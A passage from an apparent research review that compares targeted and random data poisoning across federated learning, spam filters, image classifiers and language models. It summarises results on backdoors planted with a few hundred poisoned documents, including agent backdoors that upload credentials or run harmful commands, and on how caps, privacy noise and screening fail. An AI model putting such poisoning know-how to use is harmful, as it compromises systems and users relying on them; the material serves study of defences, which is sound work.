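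Oyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about wrong labels in general. Their ideal classifier misclassifies an input when some wrong label is more probable than the right one at that input, regardless of the labels elsewhere. In their experiments, wrong labels that were most frequent far from class boundaries significantly reduced accuracy even when only 10% or 20% of all labels were wrong. They infer that any test is too optimistic if its label noise does not depend on the inputs. These experiments measured overall accuracy, so they also show that a random attacker gains by concentrating wrong labels on well-chosen inputs.

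### The chance of being selected

An attacker in a large federated system also has to wait to be picked. If a fraction $f$ of the participants are malicious and the server picks $K$ at random for a round, the chance that the round includes at least one of them is

$$1-(1-f)^K.$$

With 0.1% malicious and 100 picked, this is about 9.5%. At 1% malicious it rises to 63%, and at 5% to over 99%.

The formula treats the picks as independent, but the server picks without replacement. The number of attackers in a round therefore follows a hypergeometric distribution, as *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) points out. The difference is tiny when attackers are few. For 10 attackers among 10,000 participants, the exact chance is 9.57% instead of 9.52%. Many researchers simplify further by having the attacker take part at fixed intervals. This makes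 results less variable and methods easier to compare, but it removes the luck that a real attacker would face.

Random selection changes the timing of an attacker's influence but not its average. If attackers make up 0.1% of the population and each round selects 100 equally weighted participants, a malicious participant appears in about one round in ten and has 1% of the weight in that round. The model goes through about nine rounds of honest training between appearances, which may undo some of the attack. This makes poisoning less durable, especially if the honest participants have data on the target.

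A lone attacker may never be picked to take part in training, whatever the attack's goal. If each round picks 100 phones at random from a million, a given phone has a 9.5% chance of taking part even once in 1,000 rounds. Consistent with this, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that, without a defence, a backdoor's success depends largely on the fraction of participants who are malicious, and that reasonable success takes a large number of them.

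### Limits on the size of an update

A server can cap the length of each update. It treats the update as an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter, and if the arrow is longer than some limit $S$, the server shortens it to $S$ without changing its direction. With $K$ equally weighted participants in a round, $k$ of them malicious, the attackers' part of the average can then be no longer than

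$$\frac{kS}{K}.$$

If the cap on each update is 10 and one of the 100 participants in a round is malicious, the attacker can move the shared model by at most 0.1 in that round. Suppose the nearest model that does what the attacker wants is a distance of 2 away. Reaching it through malicious updates alone takes at least 20 of them, which means about 200 rounds if attackers make up 0.1% of all participants. Honest updates may move the model away from that target or toward it in the meantime.

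This arithmetic is the same whatever the attacker's goal. Whether a cap on update length hampers targeted or random poisoning more depends on how far each attack must move the model. A cap does nothing against a participant whose corrupted data produce an update of ordinary length, and a low cap also slows honest learning. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* found that caps were quite effective against the backdoors known in 2019, and that adding a little random noise helped further.

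### Privacy noise

Caps and noise together can provide differential privacy, a guarantee that the trained model would have been almost as likely to come out the same if any one person's data had been different. Researchers devised it to protect secrets, but it also restricts attackers, because a person whose data barely affect the model cannot do much harm with them. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) works out how far this protection extends.

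Their definition concerns single items of data. Training is ε-differentially private if changing one item can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A change to $k$ items is a series of $k$ single changes, each of which can contribute another factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. The same argument applies when the guarantee covers everything a participant contributes, which is the version that matters in federated learning. For $k$ malicious participants,

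$$P(\text{outcome with the attack}) \le e^{k\varepsilon}\, P(\text{outcome without it}).$$

If ε = 0.5 and honest training has a 1% chance of producing a model that misclassifies the attacker's chosen image, one malicious participant can raise that chance to at most 1.6%, and five can raise it to at most 12%. The attacker needs at least eight malicious participants to reach 50%, or at least 27 if the chance under honest training is one in a million.

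The bound requires more participants for outcomes that are less likely to happen by accident, and the outcome can be any property of the finished model. This comes close to supporting the idea that a more specific goal is harder, but a 20-point drop in accuracy is also very unlikely to happen by accident. The bound requires fewer participants for a mistake on a borderline image than for a collapse in accuracy.

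Ma and colleagues measure the failure of an attacker who wants exact parameters by how far the trained model is from the desired one, averaged over the noise. An attacker with $k$ items can reduce this measure by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so halving it when ε = 0.1 takes at least seven items, and no number of items can reduce it to zero. The result holds even if the attacker knows the whole training set, the learning method and the distribution of the noise, as long as the actual noise stays secret.

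Many practical systems offer a weaker guarantee that adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side for each single change. This makes it possible for malicious participants to cause an outcome that could never happen in honest training. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the probability of such an outcome is at most 0.2% with ten malicious participants and at most 34% with twenty.

The bound depends on the number of malicious participants, not their share. A large system still has an advantage, because each participant has less effect on the average and the server can hide that effect with less noise. But if the attacker controls a fixed percentage of participants, the protection fades quickly as the system grows. One percent of 10,000 participants is 100 people, and with ε = 0.5 the bound allows a factor of $e^{50}$, which is too large to be a useful limit. In an experiment with caps and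 noise in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), a backdoor remained effective when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round. Caps and noise strong enough to defeat it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. However, Ma and colleagues' own attacks did less damage than the theory permits, so the real protection may be better than the bound suggests.

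### What some participants can always achieve

The privacy bound puts a ceiling on an attacker's power in one kind of system. A theorem by Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, sets a floor for every kind. Suppose $m$ parties train a model together, and honest training has a probability $\mu$ of producing a model with some bad property. Then there is always an attack with $k$ corrupted parties that raises this probability to about

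$$\mu^{\,1-k/m}.$$

The formula is the same whether the property is a mistake on one chosen test example or a high overall error. If the corrupted parties can depart from honest behaviour only to a degree $p$ between 0 and 1, $p \cdot k/m$ replaces $k/m$. In the formula, 10% of the parties, each limited to $p = 0.2$, are equivalent to 2% with no limit.

The proof begins with an attacker who controls every party. Before sending each message, the attacker simulates the rest of the training, keeps the message if the simulated model is bad, and otherwise tries again. If a bad result has probability $\mu$ without the attack, this makes each bad result $1/\mu$ times as likely, so a bad result becomes certain. If the attacker controls only a fraction $k/m$ of the parties, each bad result becomes at least $(1/\mu)^{k/m}$ times as likely, on average over the possible choices of parties. For $\mu$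 = 1% and a tenth of the parties, the factor is $100^{0.1}$, or about 1.6. Since this is an average, at least one choice of parties must raise the probability of a bad result by at least that factor.

| Probability without an attack | With 1% of the parties | With 10% | With 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.1 in a million | 4 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1.05% | 1.58% | 10% |
| 10% | 10.2% | 12.6% | 31.6% |
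| 50% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 70.7% |

An attacker with 1% of the parties is guaranteed almost nothing, and even 10% adds little unless the bad result was fairly likely to begin with. (A 2018 draft, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, stated a much stronger bound for a single test example, by which 10% of the parties could raise a probability of 1% to 10.9%. The published version gives the formula above instead.)

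An attacker can make at least these small gains against any learning method, whatever defence it includes. The attack that guarantees them sends only correctly labelled messages that an honest party might have sent, whereas three participants who mislabel a digit can do far more against an undefended model. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for particular systems achieve more. Their theorem also assumes that the attacker can simulate how the other parties' data affects the shared model. They justify this by the cryptographic principle of assuming that an attacker has any information that might leak, but an ordinary participant would have to estimate the effect.

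The theorem neither supports nor contradicts the surveys' ranking. If a certain mistake and a certain drop in accuracy are equally likely to arise in honest training, an attacker who controls a given share of the parties is guaranteed the same increase in the probability of either.

### When a participant can send anything

Dilution, label counts and selection all concern participants who compute their updates from data. For update poisoning, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single participant can set a plain or weighted average of the updates to any value if its weight is not zero and it knows what the others have sent.

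The proof takes one line of algebra. If participant $i$ has weight $\lambda_i$ and sends $V_i$, and the last of $n$ participants wants the average to equal $U$, it sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\right).$$

In the hospital example, A and B together contribute 1.92 to the weighted average. If somebody at C wants a shared value of 5.00, C has to supply the missing 3.08. Its weight is 0.1, so it sends 30.8. With a weight of one in a million, it would send a number in the millions. Because an attacker can make up for a smaller share by sending a bigger number, a small share protects the model only if the server limits the size of updates or participants compute them honestly.

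A targeted attacker has a disadvantage here. To make the model end up with chosen parameters, C must know or estimate what A and B will send, whereas an attacker who only wants to ruin the model can send any enormous number.

A server can use a rule other than averaging. Blanchard and colleagues note that it could give a malicious participant a weight of zero, but it would first have to identify that participant. They also considered choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This rule works against one attacker but fails against two, because one can send an extreme update that shifts the centre of the group while the other places an update at the new centre.

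Krum scores each update by its squared distances to only its nearest neighbours, and uses the update with the lowest score. With 30 participants, it can tolerate up to 13 attackers if the honest updates agree closely enough. It then guarantees that the chosen update points, on average, in roughly the direction that reduces the model's overall error. Such an update can still make the model misread a rare input.

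## Experiments on pooled training data

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested both targeted and random poisoning on the same system, SpamBayes. Huang and colleagues later used the two attacks as examples in their taxonomy. In the study, one filter serves an organisation and trains on everyone's incoming mail, so anybody who can send the organisation an email can contribute training data. The attacker's messages always enter the training set labelled as spam. Both attacks try to make the filter block legitimate mail.

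### One spam filter, two goals

SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). If a word $w$ appears in a fraction $s_w$ of the spam in the training set and a fraction $h_w$ of the legitimate mail, its raw score is

$$\frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}.$$

The filter smooths these scores, combines those of the most telling words in a new message, and labels the message legitimate, spam or unsure.

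In a training set of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, a word that appears in 50 legitimate messages and no spam has a raw score of 0. After the filter trains on 101 attack messages that contain the word, its score rises to 0.66. The same attack raises the score of a common word, one that appears in half the legitimate mail and a fifth of the spam, only from 0.29 to 0.30. The attacker has most influence over rare words, for the same reason that a small share of the data can outnumber the honest labels on rare inputs.

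In the random attack, every message contains a whole vocabulary, such as the 90,000 most common words in a collection of newsgroup postings. Nelson and colleagues added 101 such messages to 10,000 ordinary ones, and the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. In the targeted attack, the messages contain words that the attacker expects to find in one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker guessed half the target's words and added 100 messages to 5,000 ordinary ones, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

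On these figures, the random attack did more damage than the targeted attack with half the share of poisoned data, but only if that share is counted in messages. Nelson and colleagues point out that 204 of the newsgroup messages, 2% of the total, held 6.4 times as many words as all the ordinary mail. A random attacker usually has to spread poisoned data over many inputs, but here nothing limited the length of a message, so each one could damage the score of almost every word.

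The targeted attack depended heavily on what the attacker knew. With 300 attack messages, guessing just 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the 20 targets. (The paper describes these 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but they are 6% of 5,000.)

Nelson and colleagues also show that the two attacks differ only in what the attacker knows. Adding a word to an attack message raises that word's score without changing the scores of other words, and a higher word score never makes a message look more legitimate. An attacker who knows nothing about the coming mail should therefore include every possible word. One who knows the target exactly can leave out the words that are not in it, which makes the attack messages shorter but no more effective than a message containing every word.

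*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), a follow-up by the same group, tested both attacks with attack emails making up 1% of inboxes of about 1,000 messages. It also tested a defence that screens the training data. The table gives the percentage of legitimate mail, or of targeted emails, that the filter marked as spam or unsure.

| Attack | Without screening | With screening |
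|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% |
| Random, English dictionary | 34% | 5% |
| Random, newsgroup words | 53% | 5% |
| Random, every possible word | 95% | 5% |
| Targeted, 10% of words guessed | 22% | 21% |
| Targeted, 30% guessed | 70% | 64% |
| Targeted, 50% guessed | 94% | 81% |
| Targeted, 90% guessed | 100% | 80% |
| Targeted, all guessed | 100% | 79% |

For an attacker who guesses half the words, the 2010 figure of 94% is far above the 2008 figure of 32%, even though the 2010 attacker had a smaller share of the training data. The 2008 figure probably counts only targets marked as spam outright. The 2010 figure for those is 23%.

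Without screening, an attacker who could guess 30% of the words in the target email was more likely to block it than the newsgroup attack was to block any given email, but an attacker who could guess only 10% was less likely to. Targeted poisoning was therefore harder on this filter because it required more knowledge, and whether it was also less reliable depended on how much the attacker knew. The random attack still did more damage per message, since the same ten or so messages blocked about half of all legitimate mail.

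### Why screening missed the targeted attack

The defence, called Reject On Negative Impact, tests each message before the filter is trained on it. It trains one small filter with the message and one without, then compares them on messages with known labels. If the message makes the filter noticeably worse, the defence rejects it.

In the 2008 version, the test set had 50 messages. Each random-attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every random-attack message and no ordinary spam. The same test could not tell targeted-attack messages from ordinary spam, because the email they were meant to block had not arrived and nothing in the test set resembled it.

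The larger experiment in 2010 gave slightly different results. Screening removed 7% of the targeted-attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. Attacks based on better guesses shared more words with other legitimate mail, so their damage began to show on the test set. But most well-informed attacks still succeeded, as the table shows. Even when there was no attack, screening rejected about 3% of ordinary messages and slightly reduced accuracy on legitimate mail.

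With this defence in place, the random attack no longer worked at all, so the targeted attack was easier by any measure of success. The only hard part of the targeted attack was guessing the words.

### Image classifiers

SpamBayes counts words, and random poisoning attacks on it exploit that. In early experiments on neural networks, targeted poisoning was easier than random poisoning, at least by the share of the training data an attacker had to poison.

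In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled copies of each image to the correctly labelled original. The networks still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. This fits the calculation that random labels fail unless they make up nearly all the data. Of the 101 labels on an image, about 11 are correct and each of the nine wrong labels appears about ten times, so the correct label is still the most common.

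Carefully designed random poisoning works only slightly better. Lu, Kamath and Yu, in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), optimised the poisoned examples to do as much damage as possible. With poisoned data equal to about 3% of the training set, they lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. Geiping and colleagues, in *Witches' Brew* (2021), needed far less poisoned data for a targeted attack. They got networks to misclassify one chosen photograph by slightly altering about 0.1% of the images in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

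As in the earlier theorems, the targeted attacker needs a smaller share mainly because the goal is smaller. Lowering overall accuracy by one percentage point on ImageNet's standard test of 50,000 images requires 500 extra mistakes.

Targeted attacks on image classifiers were also unreliable. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild and colleagues reran published attacks under the same conditions because the original tests were too different to compare. Success depended heavily on details of the test, and some methods did not generalize to realistic conditions. An attacker who cannot choose the victim's network or training procedure may therefore fail even with the share of poisoned data that worked in the paper introducing the attack.

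### Counting documents instead of percentages

All the experiments so far measure the attacker's effort as a share of the training data. For backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned documents appears to be the right measure instead. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number needed hardly changes as the training set grows.

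Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so they used about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, to separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

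The backdoor was supposed to make a model write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, where the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's normal training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

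A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gave the same result in further training of an existing model. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The same was true in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a general language model into an assistant. When Souly and colleagues taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo the German backdoor, success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Under a formula they fitted to similar experiments on the model Llama 3.1, this hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples required by only three or four. They warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

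One reason may be that honest text almost never contains the trigger, so the attacker supplies nearly all the examples that do, however large the training set is. No honest examples counteract what the model learns from them. Dilution then only slows the attack, and a larger training set compensates because it takes more training steps to get through. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset some dilution. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned examples needed also stayed nearly constant when they changed the amount of data and kept the model the same.

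This undermines the idea that a model trained on pooled data is protected when an attacker supplies only a small share of it. In the largest training set, the 250 documents were about one part in 600,000. If 600,000 people had contributed equal amounts of text, one of them could have supplied the whole attack. But a limit on the absolute size of each contribution would have helped, since a lone participant with 100 documents would have failed. Shen and colleagues' remark about participants who each supply "a small portion" of the data is therefore right about this attack only if it means few documents rather than a low percentage.

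This result concerns backdoors and may not extend to targets that also appear in honest data, such as ordinary sevens, because a larger training set contains more honest examples of them.

### How far the constant number holds

Experiments in 2026 have confirmed that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed for a backdoor to work varies greatly. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports one of the lowest numbers, for backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained on top of an existing model. The backdoor worked about half the time with 19 poisoned examples and more than 90% of the time with 23. Accuracy on clean data stayed between 94.5% and 96.8%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

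Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, needed many more poisoned examples. Their backdoor makes an AI agent, a model that can run commands on a computer, upload the user's credentials without mentioning it. In 161 fine-tuning runs on one model, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when almost half the data was poisoned, and success became common at about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data showed no steady relation to success. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so these runs test dilution less strongly than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, where it varied a hundredfold.

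The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the attack stayed targeted. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. The model learns from clean data when not to misbehave, so an attacker who wants a hidden backdoor needs clean data too. In this case, a targeted attack has to meet an extra condition, because too large a share of poisoned examples makes it fail.

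Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of one another, so the attacker could not have used training loss, the usual measure of training progress, to tell which runs had worked.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then trained the models to work as agents in three clean stages. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command. They counted the attack as successful on a test request if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts, which is more generous than allowing only one.

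At a poisoned share of 0.1%, success rates for their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ranged from 0% to 92.7%, depending on the trigger and on how they had written the poisoned documents. The share alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will work. They also tested lower shares for one trigger, with a single run at each share. The success rate fell from 20% at 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. They attributed the slight rise at the lowest share to chance.

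| Source | What the backdoor does | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Changes a classification | 23 | Over 90% success |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Switches to German | 50–90 | Over 80% success |
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | Produces gibberish | 250 | Works at every model size |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Uploads credentials | About 1,000 | Often at least 90% success |
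| Hu and colleagues | Runs a harmful command | 2,500 | 1.4% success in 32 attempts |

The last result shows that a few hundred documents are not enough for every backdoor. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 short documents had almost no effect, even though they contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. A command is a more specific output than gibberish, which may make it harder to teach. But Hu and colleagues also measured success after a great deal of clean training, and Souly and colleagues did not, so comparing the two studies doesn't separate the effect of a specific goal from that of later training.

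### Whether the effect lasts

Later clean training weakened the backdoors in some of Souly and colleagues' experiments. The German backdoor faded slowly as a model continued ordinary training. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Training against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of answering German questions in English cut the success rate below 30%.

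Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor hardly faded. It succeeded on 92.0% of requests after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Its final success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

A targeted effect without a trigger grew gradually as poisoning increased, unlike backdoors, which had sharp thresholds. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted comments in the training text that favoured one of two named things, then measured how often models preferred it. A small model of 65 million parameters preferred it 55.3% of the time without poisoning, 58.3% when planted comments made up 0.001% of the tokens, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. These results don't show whether the number of planted comments or their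 share of the training data caused the increase, because the two rise together when the size of the training set is fixed.

After clean fine-tuning, the small model kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Larger models therefore retained less of the planted preference, although they had retained Hu and colleagues' backdoor better than smaller ones did. This may be because fine-tuning data seldom contain a backdoor's trigger but do affect how a model answers ordinary questions. These experiments don't show whether targeted poisoning generally fades sooner than random poisoning, because none of them measured the effect of a random attack after the same later training.

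### Random poisoning of language models

The damage from random poisoning does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training text and compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size and training. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, which shows how much worse the model has become at predicting ordinary language. The results roughly followed a power law,

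$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. If $a$ is 1, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth. If $a$ is 2, it cuts the damage to a hundredth. Halder and colleagues report that in larger models the exponent starts near 1 and rises during training, so a small share protects them somewhat more than proportionally. In smaller models it starts near 1 and falls.

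In a simple theory, the exponent would be exactly 2. A small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and if the clean model is at a smooth minimum of the error, the error rises with the square of that distance. The measured exponents are not whole numbers, so at least one of these assumptions must fail in real training.

Halder and colleagues propose an explanation based on rare examples, using a regression model simple enough to solve exactly. Each training example provides information about only one of many features. If every feature has many honest examples, they dilute the poison. If each has only a few, most features receive no poison, but a single poisoned example can overwhelm the honest ones for its feature. In one version of the model, the damage is proportional to the poisoned share, ε, when honest data are plentiful, and to √ε when they are scarce.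 Cutting the poisoned share a hundredfold therefore reduces the damage a hundredfold with plentiful honest data, but only tenfold with scarce data. Random poisoning also does disproportionate harm where honest examples are few.

Halder and colleagues have not established the assumptions that connect this model to real language models. They also used larger poisoned shares than researchers use for backdoors, and the power law may not hold for very small shares. If it held with an exponent of 1 and model size made no difference, 250 corrupted documents would do about 22 times less damage among 260 billion tokens than among 12 billion, but Souly and colleagues' backdoor worked about equally well in both.

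## Experiments in which participants corrupt only their own data

When participants keep their data to themselves, the server cannot inspect it for poisoned examples. Shen and colleagues tested targeted poisoning under these conditions in 2016.

### Attacks on handwritten digits

Shen and colleagues ran an experiment on handwritten digits in which three, six or nine of the 30 participants replaced all their data with mislabelled copies of one digit. They repeated it for every pair of true digit and false label. Without an attack, the model classified 86% of the test images correctly.

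| Malicious participants | Average success rate | Average accuracy drop | Smallest and largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 (10%) | 65% | 9 points | 2 and 15 |
| 6 of 30 (20%) | 91% | 16 points | 7 and 27 |
| 9 of 30 (30%) | 96% | 24 points | 15 and 68 |

The 99% success rate in the paper's abstract is the highest achieved with three malicious participants, not the average. Success varied widely between pairs of digits. The model misclassified 94% of zeros as sixes but only 3% of fours as zeros. Shen and colleagues attribute this difference to how far apart the network places the two digits in each pair.

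A specific goal can make an attack much harder when few participants are malicious. With three malicious participants, an attacker who wanted the model to systematically misread any digit as another could choose an easy pair, but one who needed it to read fours as zeros would almost always fail. With nine, success rates ranged from 89% to 100% across all pairs, so the choice of pair hardly mattered.

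The attacks also damaged digits they were not aimed at. If the model misread one digit every time and the other nine were unaffected, its accuracy would fall by about 9 points. With nine malicious participants, accuracy fell by 24 points on average. When they relabelled sevens as ones, it fell by 68 points to about 18%, which is not much better than guessing.

The damage probably comes from the large number of images that share one label. When nine participants relabel sevens as ones, 37% of all the training images carry the label "1", which would push the model toward answering "1" whenever an image is unclear. Losing the nine participants' honest data explains little of the damage, because accuracy was only 3 points below normal when Shen and colleagues retrained the model without those participants.

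With nine malicious participants, even the smallest drop was 15 points, so all of those attacks noticeably reduced accuracy on other digits. Avent and colleagues' stricter definition requires a targeted attack to preserve accuracy on other inputs, so these attacks could count as failures under it, although the worst of them did the kind of broad damage that a random attack aims for.

### Attacks on traffic signs

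In their traffic-sign experiment, Shen and colleagues gave each of 30 participants 1,300 images from a German collection with 43 kinds of sign. They tested two attacks, one meant to make the model classify a cycle-crossing sign as a wild-animal warning, and the other to make it classify a 20 km/h speed limit sign as 80 km/h.

| Malicious participants | Success, cycle crossing | Success, speed limit | Accuracy drop |
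|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 3% | not reported | 1 point |
| 3 of 30 (10%) | 31% | 26% | 2 points in both |
| 6 of 30 (20%) | 18% | 17% | 3 and 6 points |
| 9 of 30 (30%) | 79% | 61% | 9 and 10 points |

The attack success rate fell when the number of malicious participants rose from three to six. The drop was probably due to chance, because results varied greatly between runs. When six malicious participants poisoned 90% of their data in the cycle-crossing attack, the success rate ranged from 1.6% to 57.8%. An attacker with only one try could not rely on the average.

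Comparing the numbers of wrong and right labels predicts the traffic-sign results poorly. If all 43 signs were equally common, one malicious participant's 1,300 wrong labels would outnumber about 880 right ones, yet the attack almost never worked. With nine malicious participants, wrong labels would outnumber right ones by about 18 to 1, yet the attack still failed in a fifth to two-fifths of cases. The comparison does somewhat better for digits, where it predicts that three malicious participants would narrowly succeed, and the average success rate was 65%.

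One possible explanation is that the attackers had too few different pictures. A participant with 1,300 images has about 30 pictures of an average sign, so an attacker's poisoned data would consist of those 30, each copied more than 40 times. A network can learn the wrong label for 30 particular pictures without applying it to new pictures of the same sign. In the digit experiments, each attacker had about 200 different pictures of the target and copied each one only ten times.

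If this is right, it partly supports the remark about small contributions. A participant with little data may have few or no examples of the target, whereas a random attacker can mislabel whatever it has. The handicap would come from a lack of varied examples rather than from dilution, and an attacker with other pictures of the target would not have it. Shen and colleagues did not test this, and the two experiments also used different networks.

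### Attackers who poison only part of their data

In another set of runs, the malicious participants relabelled fives as threes but poisoned only 14%, 18% or 20% of their data. The table gives the average success rates.

| Malicious participants | 14% of their data poisoned | 18% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 21% | 20% | 21% |
| 6 of 30 | 34% | 38% | 45% |
| 9 of 30 | 54% | 69% | 68% |

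Nine participants who each poisoned a fifth of their data corrupted 6% of all the training data. The model then misclassified 68% of fives as threes, while its overall accuracy fell by only 5 points. When nine participants poisoned all their data, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on average across all pairs of digits, but accuracy fell by 24 points. The extra poison therefore seems to have harmed the rest of the model more than it helped the targeted attack, although this compares one pair of digits with the average for all pairs.

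Here the label count errs in the opposite direction. The nine participants supply 3,600 mislabeled fives against at least 4,200 correctly labeled ones, so the attack should have failed. With three participants and 14% poisoned, at most 13% of the fives are mislabeled, yet the success rate was still 21%. Some of that must be ordinary error, since fives and threes look alike and even the clean model misclassifies 14% of test images. But the results suggest that the success rate rises gradually with the attacker's share of the target's labels, rather than jumping at one half as a simple majority rule implies.

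A more recent paper, *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026), simulated 100 vehicles that jointly train a model to classify road surfaces from camera images. The server picked 20 vehicles in each of 60 rounds. Thirty of the 100 were malicious and relabelled the images they already had of one kind of road, leaving their other images unchanged. The table gives results for one network without any defence.

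| True surface and false label | Number of classes | Success rate without and with the attack | Overall accuracy without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, labelled dry | 6 | 6% and 31% | 85% and 73% |
| Gravel, labelled asphalt | 4 | 3% and 44% | 80% and 70% |
| Severely uneven, labelled smooth | 3 | 10% and 50% | 75% and 69% |

These attackers made up 30% of the participants and, because they did not add copies, also held about 30% of the labels on the target. Honest labels outnumbered theirs by more than two to one, but the model still gave the wrong answer they had chosen in a third to a half of cases. Chance may have helped them, because the server's random picks sometimes include more than the usual six malicious vehicles and the vehicles' data were unevenly distributed. In some rounds, the attackers may therefore have held most of the images of the target.

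Unlike most researchers, Liu and Papadimitratos also report how often the model made the same mistake without an attack. These rates, 3% to 10%, are low enough that the attack must account for most of the errors. They add that a car is in danger if it mistakes an uneven road for a smooth one, but only slows down if it makes the opposite mistake. An attacker who wants to cause accidents therefore needs the model to classify uneven roads as smooth.

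### Random and targeted poisoning on the same system

None of these experiments included a random attack. *FedMID* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a defence, tested both targeted and random attacks on one system with the same number of malicious participants. Twenty participants trained an image classifier for 100 rounds, and the server picked half of them in each round.

In the random attack, malicious participants gave random labels to 80% or 100% of their images. In the targeted attack, they added a small mark to 50% or 80% of their images and labelled those images as one chosen class to plant a backdoor. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, when no defence was used.

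| Malicious participants | Accuracy, random labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Success rate of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 75.1% | not applicable |
| 2 of 20 (10%) | 71.8% | 72.2% | 31% |
| 3 of 20 (15%) | 72.3% | 72.2% | 40% |
| 4 of 20 (20%) | 67.8% | 69.3% | 51% |
| 5 of 20 (25%) | 66.2% | 69.4% | 50% |

With two or three malicious participants, the backdoor lowered accuracy about as much as the random labels did, and it also made the model give the chosen answer on at least a third of the marked images. With four or five, the random labels lowered accuracy slightly more. These figures are averages over the last ten rounds, during which accuracy typically varied by 2 to 5 points, so small differences mean little.

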